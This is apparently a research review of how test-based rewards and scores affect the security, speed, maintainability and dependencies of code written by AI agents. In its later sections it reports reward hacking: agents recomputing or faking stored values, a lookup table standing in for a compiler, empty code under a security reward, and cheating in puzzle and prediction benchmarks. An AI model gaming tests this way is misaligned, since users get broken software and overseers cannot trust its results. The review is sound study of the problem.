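| Benchmark | Quality examined | Programs passing the tests | Programs passing the quality check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSQL | Resistance to SQL attacks | 65% → 87% | 88% → 6% |
| SecCodePLT+ | Absence of 17 kinds of security weakness | 30% → 78% | 39% → 35% |
| APPS+ | Maintainability, mainly correct use of types | 59% → 67% | 16% → 15% |

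Before training, the model wrote 50 programs on SafeSQL that were both correct and safe. After training, it wrote three. The two smaller models' security scores on SafeSQL also fell, from 54% to 5% and from 46% to 8%. Most changes on the other two benchmarks were small, but the smallest model's security score on SecCodePLT+ fell from 36% to 14%.

Yao and colleagues do not explain the collapse on SafeSQL. A likely reason is that pasting text into a query is simpler than supplying it separately, so unsafe programs passed the tests slightly more often and their advantage compounded, as with the input checks. The same explanation would fit the maintainability result if type annotations have little effect on whether a program passes.

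The analysis tool errs on the side of flagging code, so some of what it flags may be safe in practice. But false alarms would have to account for nearly all of the fall on SafeSQL to change the conclusion. The bigger limitation is that the models are small, date from 2024, and wrote short programs in one go. A larger model that already writes safe queries almost every time would produce few unsafe ones for training to reinforce.

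### Faster programs as a by-product

The results for speed are more favourable. In *RLPF*, Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B with a reward for correctness alone and tested it on 306 tasks, each with a simple reference solution to beat. The share of programs that were correct rose from 11% to 50%, and the share that were both correct and faster than the reference rose from 8% to 32%. The second increase came mainly from more programs being correct.

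Among the correct programs, the share that was no faster than the reference rose from 26% (9 of 34) before training to 37% (56 of 153) after. This rise could easily be chance, and the newly solved tasks may also be ones where the reference is hard to beat. When Jing and colleagues rewarded speed as well, the share fell to 15%, and slightly more programs were correct. So training on correctness alone missed many possible speedups, but there is little sign that it made the code slower.

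Chambon and colleagues found a similar pattern on problems from programming contests. After training on correctness, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 43.5% of problems, but only 18.0% with a program that also ranked in the faster half of human solutions. They call this a sharp drop, which seems too harsh. If the correct programs were as fast as the human ones, half of them would rank in the faster half, which is about 22% of problems and only a little above the model's result. Training with a carefully designed reward for speed raised the figure to 31.3% without reducing correctness. Both figures were measured after training, so they do not show whether the model wrote faster programs before either kind of training.

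### A reward for security alone

A model rewarded only for a quality such as security can also neglect the task itself. When Liu, Diwan and colleagues set out to train a model to write secure code, they first used an all-or-nothing reward, which an answer earned if it violated none of their checks. Models learned to write no code, since an answer without code has no security weaknesses. The researchers then gave the full reward only to answers that contained secure code. An answer that refused to write code earned 0.8, because some requests are malicious and refusing is better than writing vulnerable code.

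Under the new reward, an empty answer scores lower than a secure program but higher than a vulnerable one. With GRPO, a refusal would therefore have a positive advantage if all the other answers to the same task were vulnerable. Liu, Diwan and colleagues partly counter this by also training on ordinary security questions, where a refusal gets no reward.

In early experiments by Yao and colleagues, a model rewarded only for quality produced programs that were empty or contained only comments. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) describes a reward that discourages large changes in code length, partly because empty code would always count as safe.

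Published results vary on whether rewarding quality alone leads models to write trivial code, though Kadam concludes from the literature that it does. When Yao and colleagues trained their smallest model only on the maintainability check, nearly all its programs passed the check, but its test pass rate fell from 20% to 4%. After the same training, their 7-billion-parameter model passed the check 94% of the time, and its test pass rate fell only from 59% to 56%. Perhaps the larger model could already write working code that met the check, so training could reinforce that code instead of empty programs.

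### The missing measurements

Most studies of training do not measure side effects of this kind. Kadam's review covers 628 studies of ways to improve qualities of AI-written code other than correctness, and 124 of those studies train the model. Of these, 114 measured whether the code was correct, but only 15 measured a quality that the training had not targeted. Researchers therefore usually don't know whether training for security makes code slower, or training for speed makes code harder to read.

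When researchers do measure quality, they often use the same scoring method that supplied the reward. *Orchard* (2026), for example, reports that the quality of an agent's fixes and of the tests it wrote rose during training, but the scores came from a language model whose judgments were part of the reward. The scores could have risen because the work improved or because the agent learned to produce work that this model rates highly.

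Kadam's own experiments show how much the result can depend on the measure used. In one, Kadam trained two Gemma 4 models with a reward that combined tests and automatic code analysis, then compared them with the untrained models, using the best-ranked of four programs for each task. On the larger model, maintainability warnings fell from 19.2 to 12.9 per thousand lines. Across both models, however, human raters scored the trained versions' code only 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale, well within the margin of error. In a benchmark that attacks finished web applications, the share that was both working and secure did not clearly change on either model. Speed, which the reward left out, was better in two of six comparisons and worse in none.

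These results slightly ease the worry about speed, but the reward already included code analysis, so they provide little evidence about training on tests alone. In the table experiment, both of Ma and colleagues' agents wrote their own tests even without a suite to run, so any training on test results had not removed that habit. But nobody outside the companies knows exactly what rewards they used, and there is no earlier version of either model to compare.

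Yao and colleagues come closest to the experiment needed, but they covered only security and maintainability in short programs. To study whole projects, researchers would have to train an agent on test results alone and give it the same requests before and after training, with no tests to run. People who did not know which version had built each project could then judge its readability and packaging, and security specialists could try to break into it.

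## What suffers when the tested software works?

Nobody has run that experiment, but several researchers have inspected software that agents wrote and looked for faults its tests would not catch. Finding such faults is easier than telling whether pursuing a score caused them, because the agent might have left the same things out without one.

### A compiler that accepts invalid programs

The largest of these programs is Claude's C Compiler, which 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote from scratch in two weeks for just under $20,000. Carlini describes the process in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which Anthropic published in February 2026. A simple loop started a new session whenever an agent finished a task, and no human actively intervened. The compiler is 100,000 lines of Rust. It can build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, as well as databases such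 as SQLite and Postgres. It also passes 99% of the GCC torture suite, a set of more than 900 C programs that developers use to check production compilers.

The compiler needs GCC for one part of starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own version of that code takes up more than 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32.

Zhao and colleagues ran Claude's finished compiler on the C compiler task in SpecBench, their benchmark of visible and held-out tests. It passed 97.8% of the 46 visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap comes from 61 held-out tests that check whether the compiler rejects invalid programs. It accepted a program that declares the same variable twice, one with a `break` statement outside any loop, and one that stores text in a numerical variable. It passed more than 97% of the tests with valid programs. If that figure covers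 all 238 such held-out tests, the compiler must have accepted at least 43 of the 61 invalid programs.

The torture suite checks only that valid programs give the right results, so a compiler that never rejects anything can still pass it.

The held-out score overstates how well the compiler does on unseen tests, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests come from the torture suite, which the agents had used throughout development. Assuming the compiler passed nearly all of those, it passed only about two-thirds of the other 149. But the size of the gap also depends on how many invalid programs the benchmark's designers included, and without any the gap would almost disappear. It is more useful to know that the compiler combines features well and fails mostly on invalid programs.

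Zhao and colleagues conclude that even careful development under human guidance leaves a gap. They describe a compiler of 186,000 lines, built under continuous human supervision and entirely against the torture suite. Carlini's account differs on all three points, though the difference in size may be because the compiler grew after Carlini's article appeared, since the plan was to let the agents continue. Carlini reports working mainly on the tests and the agents' working environment, and says the agents moved on to compiling real projects once they had nearly solved the torture suite. The case is therefore weak evidence about close human supervision. It does suggest that a larger and more varied set of checks can still leave the same thing unchecked, because the source code of Linux and SQLite, like the torture suite, is valid C.

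The missing error messages hardly matter to someone who only wants to build existing software, but a programmer writing new C code would need them every day.

The compiler also produces slow programs. Even with all its optimisations on, its output is less efficient than GCC's with all optimisations off. Carlini calls the Rust code reasonable but nowhere near what an expert would write. However, Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, known for the Clang compiler and the Swift language, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

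### What maintainers would merge

Public software projects have maintainers, who decide which proposed changes to merge into the code. They consider much more than test results, including whether a change follows the project's conventions and whether anyone will be able to work with it later. In March, METR (2026) reported on four maintainers' reviews of 296 changes written by AI. The maintainers worked on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The changes came from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

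Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The rest appear to be failed changes that METR used to check whether the tests rejected good repairs, which happened on only one of 27 problems. The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, much as they normally would, and METR did not tell them whether a human or an AI had written each one.

METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes that human developers had written for the same problems and the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so a rejection does not necessarily mean a change is bad. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into a score of 50%.

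After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores. METR concludes that roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, METR's figures imply that the maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the changes that passed.

The adjusted figure is less certain than METR's error margins suggest, because they leave out the uncertainty in the baseline. The baseline comes from only 47 human changes, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. Over that range, the adjusted share of rejected changes runs from about 30% to a little over 50%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which were already part of their projects.

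Maintainers rejected changes for poor code quality, for breaking other code, or for not properly fixing the problem. The last two are functional failures that the tests had missed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes did not work properly. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

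The review also did not count some flaws against the agents. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because nobody had prompted the agents to write proper ones, and it removed leftover debugging files from the changes. The study therefore could not have detected a loss of tests, which was the clearest loss in the table-component experiment.

In other ways the comparison put the agents at a disadvantage, because they had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise a change after reviewers comment on it. METR therefore does not claim that agents cannot pass review, and it expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The models are also old now, and the repairs are small. The human versions changed about 17 lines on average.

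Estimates of what a model can do depend heavily on who or what judges success. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human about 50 minutes if success means passing the tests, and on tasks that take about 8 minutes if the maintainers have to accept the change. Newer benchmarks have started to score maintainer acceptance directly. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, from June 2026, describes one that scores whether a maintainer would merge a change, with criteria that include style and the quality of the agent's own tests.

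### Code that agents keep extending

A maintainer reviewing 17 lines can only guess how the code will hold up as people add to it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents build programs in stages, each time extending their own earlier code. It contains 36 problems with 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files for text. It then has to add support for JavaScript and C++, then searching by code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that writes its first version around Python alone will have a lot to rewrite.

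Each stage starts in a new conversation, so the code is the agent's only record of its earlier decisions. The agent receives a description of the program's outward behaviour but never the tests or their results.

Orlanski and colleagues measure two ways in which code can deteriorate. One is verbosity, the share of lines that duplicate other code or match any of 137 patterns of wasteful code. The other is structural erosion, which is high when a few complicated functions contain most of the program's logic. It uses cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a function, which grows with every decision the code makes. Each function has a mass,

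mass = complexity × √(lines of code),

and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a complexity of 3 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones 12 each, so erosion is 200/320, or about 0.63.

Erosion rose between the first and last stages in 77% of the runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. It handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, and the agent never moved the repeated logic into a separate function.

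For comparison, the researchers measured 473 public Python projects. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in the human projects, and verbosity averaged 0.44 and 0.19. Some of the difference in verbosity may come from the measure, because the researchers based the 137 patterns partly on wasteful code they had seen agents write. The programs also differ, since the agents wrote small tools from scratch, while the human projects include large frameworks with long histories.

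The upward trend is harder to dismiss. The density of the 137 patterns barely changed as the agents' programs grew, but the amount of duplicated code, which is measured without the researchers' list of patterns, nearly doubled. Erosion also rose in 53% of the human projects, so some deterioration is normal, but it was less common and much slower than in the agents' programs.

Many of these programs did not fully work. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of the stages, though it passed the tests of the main functions at 66.8%. Averaged over the models, the share of stages passing those main tests fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, as the programs grew. Bad structure might be part of the reason, but later stages may simply be harder. To separate these two explanations, researchers have to give agents the same request on different code.

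### Agent code as a base for later work

In *Built on Broken Assumptions*, Cuadron and Gupta used chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 public Python projects. They gave an agent the same request in two conditions, once on top of the human developers' code and once on top of the agent's own code, after it had retried each earlier request until the hidden tests passed. The agents did nearly as well on their own code. Across 11 models, the success rate was on average one percentage point lower than on human code, with differences ranging from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher.

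Mistakes that nobody noticed did much more harm. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded for five of the models. The last two columns come from runs in which the agents built on their own earlier output, whether or not it was correct.

| Model | On human code | On its own verified code | With one earlier request still failing | With three or more still failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
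| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 78.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.8% | 91.2% | 92.2% | 61.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.2% | 94.0% | 89.4% | 69.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 95.1% | 94.6% | 87.1% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.6% | 91.3% | 84.2% | 66.5% |

Harder requests tend to come after failures, so the effect looks larger in the last two columns than it is. To check this, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the requests that followed an unnoticed mistake, but with the developers' code in place of the faulty code. The agents still failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often than they did with the faulty code.

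For the ten models in the main comparison, the average failure rate rises from about 5.5% when they build on human code to 6.4% when they build on verified agent code. That difference of about one percentage point may understate the harm, since it means roughly a sixth more failures. If failures were independent, the chance of getting through 20 requests without one would fall from about 32% to 26%. For most of the models, though, the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Only three models had a clear difference, of 3 to 4 points.

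This seems hard to reconcile with the deterioration that Orlanski and colleagues measured, but the agents in SlopCodeBench started with an empty folder. Cuadron and Gupta's agents added to projects that people had already designed, so they inherited a sound structure. Cuadron and Gupta also measure only whether the next change works, and note that the benchmark does not cover readability. Another agent wrote that change, and it may cope with a 240-line function better than a tired human would. So verified agent code appears to be a good base for more agent work over 20 requests, but these results do not show whether people can maintain it as easily.

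### Dependencies that only one machine has

A program can also work on its developer's computer but fail to start on others. Most programs rely on packages that other people wrote, called dependencies, and the manifest has to list them so that an installation tool can fetch them. If the developer's computer already has a package, every test still passes there even when the manifest omits it.

Vangala and Malik (2026), in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, tested whether programs written by Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini Code Assist would run in a clean system that contained little beyond the tools for the program's language. Each agent wrote 50 programs, such as a file encryptor and a spell checker, in each of four languages, and the researchers tried to run them all. The instructions described the clean system and told the agent to list every dependency with its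 exact version number, including the packages that its chosen packages needed.

On the first attempt, Claude's programs ran 96% of the time in JavaScript and 86% in Python, but only 36% in C++ and 18% in Java. Gemini, by contrast, did better in C++ (80%) than in Python (32%). When a program failed, the researchers gave the agent the error message and let it try again, up to ten times. Nearly every program then ran, usually after one to three repairs, and Claude's success rate reached 100% in all four languages.

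A program's first failure could come from a missing dependency or an ordinary coding mistake. In C++, 28 of Claude's 32 first failures came from assuming that the system already had a library such as OpenSSL, which handles encryption. The same assumption caused five of Codex's 28 first failures and none of Gemini's ten.

Vangala and Malik also recorded which packages each program loaded when it ran. In JavaScript, about half of the packages on the agents' lists were never loaded, but each program was run only once, so a package that only a rarely used feature needs would count as unnecessary. About 62% of the loaded packages were not on the lists. These include packages that the installation tool fetches automatically because a listed package needs them. Leaving those out violated the researchers' instructions, but the program could still run. The method hardly works for C++, because many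 libraries become part of the finished program and are not loaded separately when it runs.

Some of the extra packages really are unnecessary. On tasks that the researchers judged solvable with a language's built-in library alone, Claude still added outside packages about 92% of the time. The user has to update each extra package and check it for security problems. When Claude did the same task three times, it never produced the same list of packages in all three runs. Vangala and Malik treat this as a failure of reproducibility, which seems a little harsh, since three different programs may well need different packages. But because the lists differ, a security review of one version cannot simply carry over to the next.

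### Crowded out or never present?

In the table-component experiment, the same agents worked with and without the test suite, and they stopped writing their own tests when they had access to it. None of these five studies makes such a comparison. In three of them, however, the agents are unlikely to have neglected quality to raise a score they could see, because they had no access to the tests that graded them. METR used runs from Epoch AI, which says that a model in SWE-bench Verified receives the old code and a description of the problem, and that the tests run only after it has finished. The agents in SlopCodeBench and in Cuadron and Gupta's study also worked without the hidden tests or their results.

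The agents may have picked up the habit earlier, from training on test results. They could also have learned it by imitation, since models learn to program from large amounts of human code, much of it mediocre. The studies do not show which cause is responsible, because none includes the same model before and after training on tests.

The evidence is better on whether the agents could have written cleaner code. Orlanski and colleagues repeated their experiment with an added instruction to avoid listed patterns of verbose and over-engineered code. The table shows each measure without and with the instruction.

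| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Stages passing every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

With the instruction, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had less erosion than the average human project. So they were able to write better code than they did under the standard instruction, which only asked them to solve the problem and keep track of dependencies. Their code usually still got worse from stage to stage, but it started out much better.

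The cleaner code cost 11% to 25% more to produce, and GPT-5.5 passed every test at 11 fewer of the 196 stages. The economists' model predicts such a drop when two tasks compete for effort, but this one may be partly luck, because the figures without the instruction come from each model's best run. Cleaner code also did not improve correctness at later stages, where one would expect good structure to help.

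Claude's C Compiler is different because its agents could run the torture suite throughout, so narrowing is a real possibility. But scarce effort is a poor explanation for the missing error messages, because a compiler must know which loop a `break` statement leaves in order to translate it, and reporting that there is no loop takes very little extra code. More likely, no failing test drew the agents' attention to invalid programs. Carlini had asked for a compiler compatible with GCC, which implies rejecting invalid programs, but he did not say so explicitly.

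Neglect is a weaker explanation for why the compiler produces slow programs and why its own code is mediocre. Carlini assigned one agent to make the compiled programs efficient, another to merge duplicate code, and a third to criticise and improve the design. Carlini also tried hard to remove several of the compiler's limitations, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that already worked. This looks like the limit of what the model could do in early 2026.

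The undeclared dependencies fit neither account well. Vangala and Malik blame the models' training data, which they think comes largely from well-equipped developers' machines. The difference between Claude and Gemini in C++ is consistent with that, but the study did not examine any training data. The agents had explicit instructions to list every dependency and still left some out. They also had to write the manifest before anyone tried the program on the clean system. They repaired nearly all the programs once the researchers gave them the error message, so they had mostly lacked a way to find out that something was missing.

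## When is the core deliverable lost, and when only the craft around it?

Most of the software in these studies did its main job and fell short elsewhere. In the table-component experiment, however, some agents passed nearly every test while the requested library was unused or missing. This may be because the core deliverable is at risk when agents can pass the tests without building it and doing so takes less work. If they could pass only by building it, craft and untested behaviour would suffer instead.

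This rule is this report's synthesis of results from the studies, none of which contains it. Some of the results fit it badly. "Cost" here means whatever it takes for the agent to make a test pass, including time, text processed and failed attempts.

### A store that stopped storing

A key-value store is a simple database that saves each value under a key, which a program later uses to get the value back. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes Jitskit, a group of agents that write such stores from scratch. One agent plans a design and another writes the code. If the store passes a set of correctness checks, its score is the number of operations it performs per second. The process runs for 50 rounds.

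In one run, the speed rose roughly sixfold after about 12 rounds without progress. The gain surprised a human reviewer, who read the code. The test data came from YCSB, a standard benchmark that computes each value from its key and a small seed. The agent's store kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value at every read. The reads returned the right bytes, so the checks passed, but the store no longer held the data. In the paper's standard workload, 250 million values of 100 bytes take up 25 gigabytes, while the seeds would take up only 4 gigabytes and fit in memory, which is much faster than disk.

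Another key-value store kept only one bit per key, generated fake values on request, and showed a 37-fold gain. An application that saved customer records in it would have got fake data back.

The sixfold gain fits the rule well. The bypass was possible because the test values were predictable, and it was probably easier than finding another real improvement after 12 rounds without one.

Jitskit closes such bypasses with an auditing agent that regularly looks for tricks and adds tests to block them. The finished stores passed those tests, and their designs do hold data. A 30-second test cannot reveal their remaining faults. None of the stores reclaims space from old data, and several crash when they reach a fixed size limit. One silently overwrites old keys, and another discards new data when part of its index becomes too crowded.

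So the losses moved from the core to untested behaviour, as the rule predicts. But untested behaviour is not always minor. A store that overwrites old keys also fails at its core task, though the failure happens only after the test has ended.

### The requirement, model and evaluation gaps

Many of the same researchers return to the store in a later paper. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, use it to explain how software can pass its tests and still fail its users. They distinguish three gaps:

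- **The requirement gap** lies between what people want and what the written requirements say.
- **The model gap** lies between the conditions that the developers assume and those in the real world.
- **The evaluation gap** appears when the tests accept a program that breaks a written requirement under the assumed conditions.

In their account, the store exploited the first two. It was not required to keep the values its clients supply, and the benchmark's values were predictable, whereas real ones are arbitrary. Another of their cases depends only on a requirement gap. Some neural networks divide their work among parts called experts. An optimiser improved its load-balancing score by sending some experts no work, which it could do because the objective did not require it to serve them.

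A proof can close the evaluation gap by covering every case that its assumptions allow. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that the other two gaps are closed, because people's wishes and the world keep changing. They allow exceptions for narrow tasks, such as a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. This circuit has only 65,536 possible input pairs, so a suite can test them all. Even a lookup table that passes such a suite is a correct adder, so an agent cannot pass without delivering one.

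However, it is doubtful that the store's specification left out a requirement. It did say that a read must return the last value written. If that holds for arbitrary values, the store has to keep them in some form, because the information exists nowhere else. Unpredictable test values would have been enough to block this bypass.

In other cases the instructions stated the requirement plainly. Ma and colleagues asked for reusable building blocks, and Zhao and colleagues asked for a compiler. Both losses seem to have come through the evaluation gap, which is encouraging because better tests can narrow that gap. But Krentsel and colleagues do not count a failure as reward hacking if it comes only from the evaluation gap. On a strict reading, that excludes the lookup table that replaced the compiler, even though it is a clear case of cheating. It would count only if the test programs were also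 a poor model of real use.

### The known cases

The table sets out what the score counted in each case, whether a bypass was open, and what went missing.

| Case | What the score counted | Was a bypass open? | What went missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early key-value store | Speed, with correct reads | Yes: recompute predictable values | Storage of the data |
| Lookup-table compiler | Visible test programs | Yes: save their outputs | The compiler |
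| Table component, 11 near-perfect runs | Browser tests of a demo page | Yes: write the behaviour into the page | Part or all of the working library in seven runs, only craft in four |
| Agent for database analysis | Two example requests | Yes: prepare queries for both | The ability to handle other requests |
| First reward for secure code | Absence of violations | Yes: write no code | The code |
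| Load balancing among experts | Evenness of the load | Yes: send some experts no work | Service to those experts |
| Claude's C Compiler | Test programs and real projects | Probably: call GCC | Mainly error messages for invalid programs |
| SQL database with separate handlers | Tests of single features | Possibly: save the answers | Combined queries |
| Training on database tasks | Correct results | None known | Resistance to attack |
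| Finished key-value stores | Speed, with added checks | Known ones closed | Reclaiming of space, reliability in long use |

The table is weaker support for the rule than it looks. If the tests pass and the core deliverable is missing, there must have been a bypass, so the rows with a missing core could not contradict the part of the rule about bypasses. Those rows are also cases that researchers found striking enough to describe. The claim about effort could be wrong, and researchers can test it by keeping the same bypass available while making the honest work harder or easier.

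### When honest work gets harder

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports such a test, in which five models played Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle. The researchers planted two ways to cheat: a hidden solution and a bug in the game's logic. They also set five levels of difficulty, for example by adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi, where each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. For most models and games, the rate of cheating rose steadily with difficulty.

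This supports the cost condition well, though each combination of model, game and level had only ten runs. Models are also less likely to win harder games honestly, so they may have cheated because they were stuck rather than because cheating took less effort.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) found a more mixed pattern. It gave seven agents three prediction tasks, each with a shortcut that raises the score on public test data but fails on hidden data. In one task, many rows share a source, such as a user or a device. The same sources appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can predict a source's result by averaging its earlier results. The hidden data contains only new sources, which have no earlier results to average. In another, the public test rows have near-copies in the training data.

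The agents took the shortcut in 82.5% of runs on the task with repeated users and 72.5% on the one with near-copies. Across all three tasks, the rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues suggest that more data makes the honest pattern easier to learn, which fits the idea that agents take a shortcut when it is easier than the honest solution. The rate did not fall on the task with repeated users, where they think the shortcut was still the easiest way to get a high score.

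The remaining task is hard to reconcile with the rule. Its labels were coin flips, so honest work could not raise the score, and an agent could raise it only by fitting its predictions to the public answers. If only the relative difficulty of honest work and cheating mattered, the agents should have cheated most on this task, but they did so in only 16.3% of runs.

Part of the difference may come from the judging, since an agent that read the answers counted as cheating only if its final solution depended on them. The kind of shortcut probably matters too. The instructions forbade any direct use of the public answers, but averaging a user's earlier results is an ordinary step in data analysis, and legitimate if the same users will come back. Agents may be more willing to take a shortcut that looks like normal work than one that breaks an explicit rule.

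### Bypasses that agents did not take

The table experiment is a more direct check, because the same bypass was open in all 11 runs in which an agent built a demo and used the tests. Agents used the bypass in 20 of the 44 audited subsystems (four per run), so an open bypass does not always lead to the loss of the core.

GPT took the bypass in 16 of 20 opportunities and Claude in 4 of 24. Writing selection code into a page presumably takes both agents about the same effort, so effort alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The agents may differ in how strongly the request for a reusable library influences them, or in how they organise the work.

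Twelve of the 20 bypasses pose another problem for the rule, because the agent had also written library code that its demo never called. Ma and colleagues call the second copy "pure waste". Over the whole job, writing the behaviour twice almost certainly took more work than connecting the demo to the library would have. The rule holds only if it refers to the effort of the next step, such as making one failing test pass.

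Grid navigation stayed in the library in 10 of the 11 runs. This fits the effort condition, because connecting a directive to a page takes almost no code. Column resizing fits less well. It was meant to be both a directive and a service, yet the agents bypassed it as often as sorting, which was meant to be only a service. It is also easy to decide afterwards that whatever an agent did must have taken little effort, so a proper test would measure how much code each approach takes before looking at the results.

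An agent also has to find a bypass before it can use it. Liu, Krentsel and colleagues gave Claude Code the same language model and specifications as Jitskit, but without the planner, critic or auditor. It used bypasses on at least four of the 18 specifications. In one, with a 32-gigabyte memory limit and an equal mix of reads and writes, it cut values to a fixed length. With the same mix and a 16-gigabyte limit, it wrote a genuine store that was slower than the existing store FASTER. Both specifications used the same kind of test data, so a similar bypass was probably available in both.

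Claude's C Compiler is perhaps the most reassuring of these cases. The agents could probably have passed most of its tests with very little work by calling GCC, but they wrote 100,000 lines of their own code.

### Size, predictability and repeated attempts

A larger program takes more work to build, but bypassing that work does not necessarily get harder. In SpecBench, the large programs have about as many visible tests as the small ones, so a table of saved answers would need about as many entries for either. This may be one reason the largest programs had the worst gaps.

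Adding tests is only a weak defence against a lookup table, because it just makes the table longer. The table that replaced the compiler had 2,900 lines for 46 visible tests, or about 63 lines per test. At that rate, it would take about 1,600 tests to make the table as long as Claude's C Compiler. Even a table that long would take less work than its length suggests, because a short script can fill a table of any size. An agent cannot build one if it can't predict the inputs or obtain the answers. Ma and colleagues' agents saw only the names and results of the tests, which made saved answers impractical, but they could still pass the tests through the demo page.

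As with craft, whether a shortcut that relies on predictable inputs is legitimate depends on what the user asked for. One key-value store used each key directly as a position in a list, which made it 17% faster. This worked because the researchers had converted the keys in their test data to closely spaced whole numbers, and it would fail for names or random identifiers. Liu, Krentsel and colleagues point out that the same design would be a sensible specialisation if the user's real keys had this pattern.

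Repeated attempts raise the risk even if each one is fairly safe. Suppose that each attempt has a 2% chance of finding a bypass, that attempts are independent, and that a bypass always gets the highest score. A search that keeps the best result will deliver a bypass about 22% of the time after 12 attempts and 64% after 50. Real attempts build on one another, so these figures are only a rough guide. An open-ended score such as speed adds to the pressure because, unlike a pass rate, it has no fixed maximum.

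When Prasad and colleagues added a warning against such shortcuts, the share of runs that used them fell by only 6.2 points on average, to 54.0%. It fell by 24.4 points for GPT-5.4 but rose by 8.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These models are from the first half of 2026, and the newest ones may respond better.

### Value that adds and value that multiplies

The damage also depends on how the parts of a job combine. Some parts add value separately. If a working sorting function is worth 9 to a user and clear variable names are worth 1, neglecting the names loses a tenth of the total value. A necessary part acts more like a multiplier, so if other teams cannot install the function, it is worth nothing to them, however well it sorts.

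The earlier square-root example of correct output and readable code shows how large the difference can be. For each λ (the influence of the score), the table compares two kinds of value under the same division of effort.

| λ | Effort on the untested quality | Value lost if the qualities add | Value lost if they multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 1% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 5% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 23% | 80% |
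| 1 | 0 | 29% | 100% |

Without the core deliverable, the request is unmet and the rest of the work has almost no value. Losing craft usually only makes the result less valuable. Even when a missing part is essential, the user may be able to supply it. A library without a manifest cannot be published in the normal way, but a developer who notices can write the file in minutes. Replacing a missing library means doing most of the job again. Either loss is greater if a perfect score keeps anyone from noticing it until the software is in use.

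### When the loss has no limit

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when an incomplete objective leaves people worse off than before. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The robot keeps changing the world to score higher on its objective.

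The paper's first theorem is that if the process settles down, every attribute missing from the robot's objective ends at its lowest possible level. This happens because, as long as any of such an attribute is left, the robot can give up a little of it and use the freed resources for something in its objective.

This loss can be fairly mild. In one of their examples, a system that recommends content affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, so the best outcome is 5 for each, a total of 20. Suppose the system starts with 1 for revenue and engagement and 7 for diversity and well-being, a total of 16, and its objective mentions only revenue and engagement. If resources shift evenly, the total first rises to 20, then falls to 14.1 when the two mentioned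 attributes reach 7.07 and the others reach zero, so the harm comes from continuing for too long. If no attribute can fall below zero, the final total is 29% below the best, as in the last row of the table for qualities that add.

Their second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited loss. First, for any level of value, the possible states that are at least that good must form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Second, at least one unmentioned attribute must have a low enough floor. For any outcome, however poor, some floor is low enough that the robot ends up with a worse outcome. Diminishing returns contribute to this result, because each further gain in the objective is worth less while the sacrifice stays as large or grows.

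The condition about the floor matters most for software. At worst, an agent leaves out a manifest or gets it wrong, so the loss is limited. Security has a much lower floor, because a program that leaks its customers' records can be far worse than no program. Something that looks peripheral during development may therefore be the most dangerous thing to leave untested.

The theorem also assumes that the objective keeps rising whenever a mentioned attribute improves. A pass rate violates this assumption because it cannot rise above 100%, so the theorem fits a speed score better.

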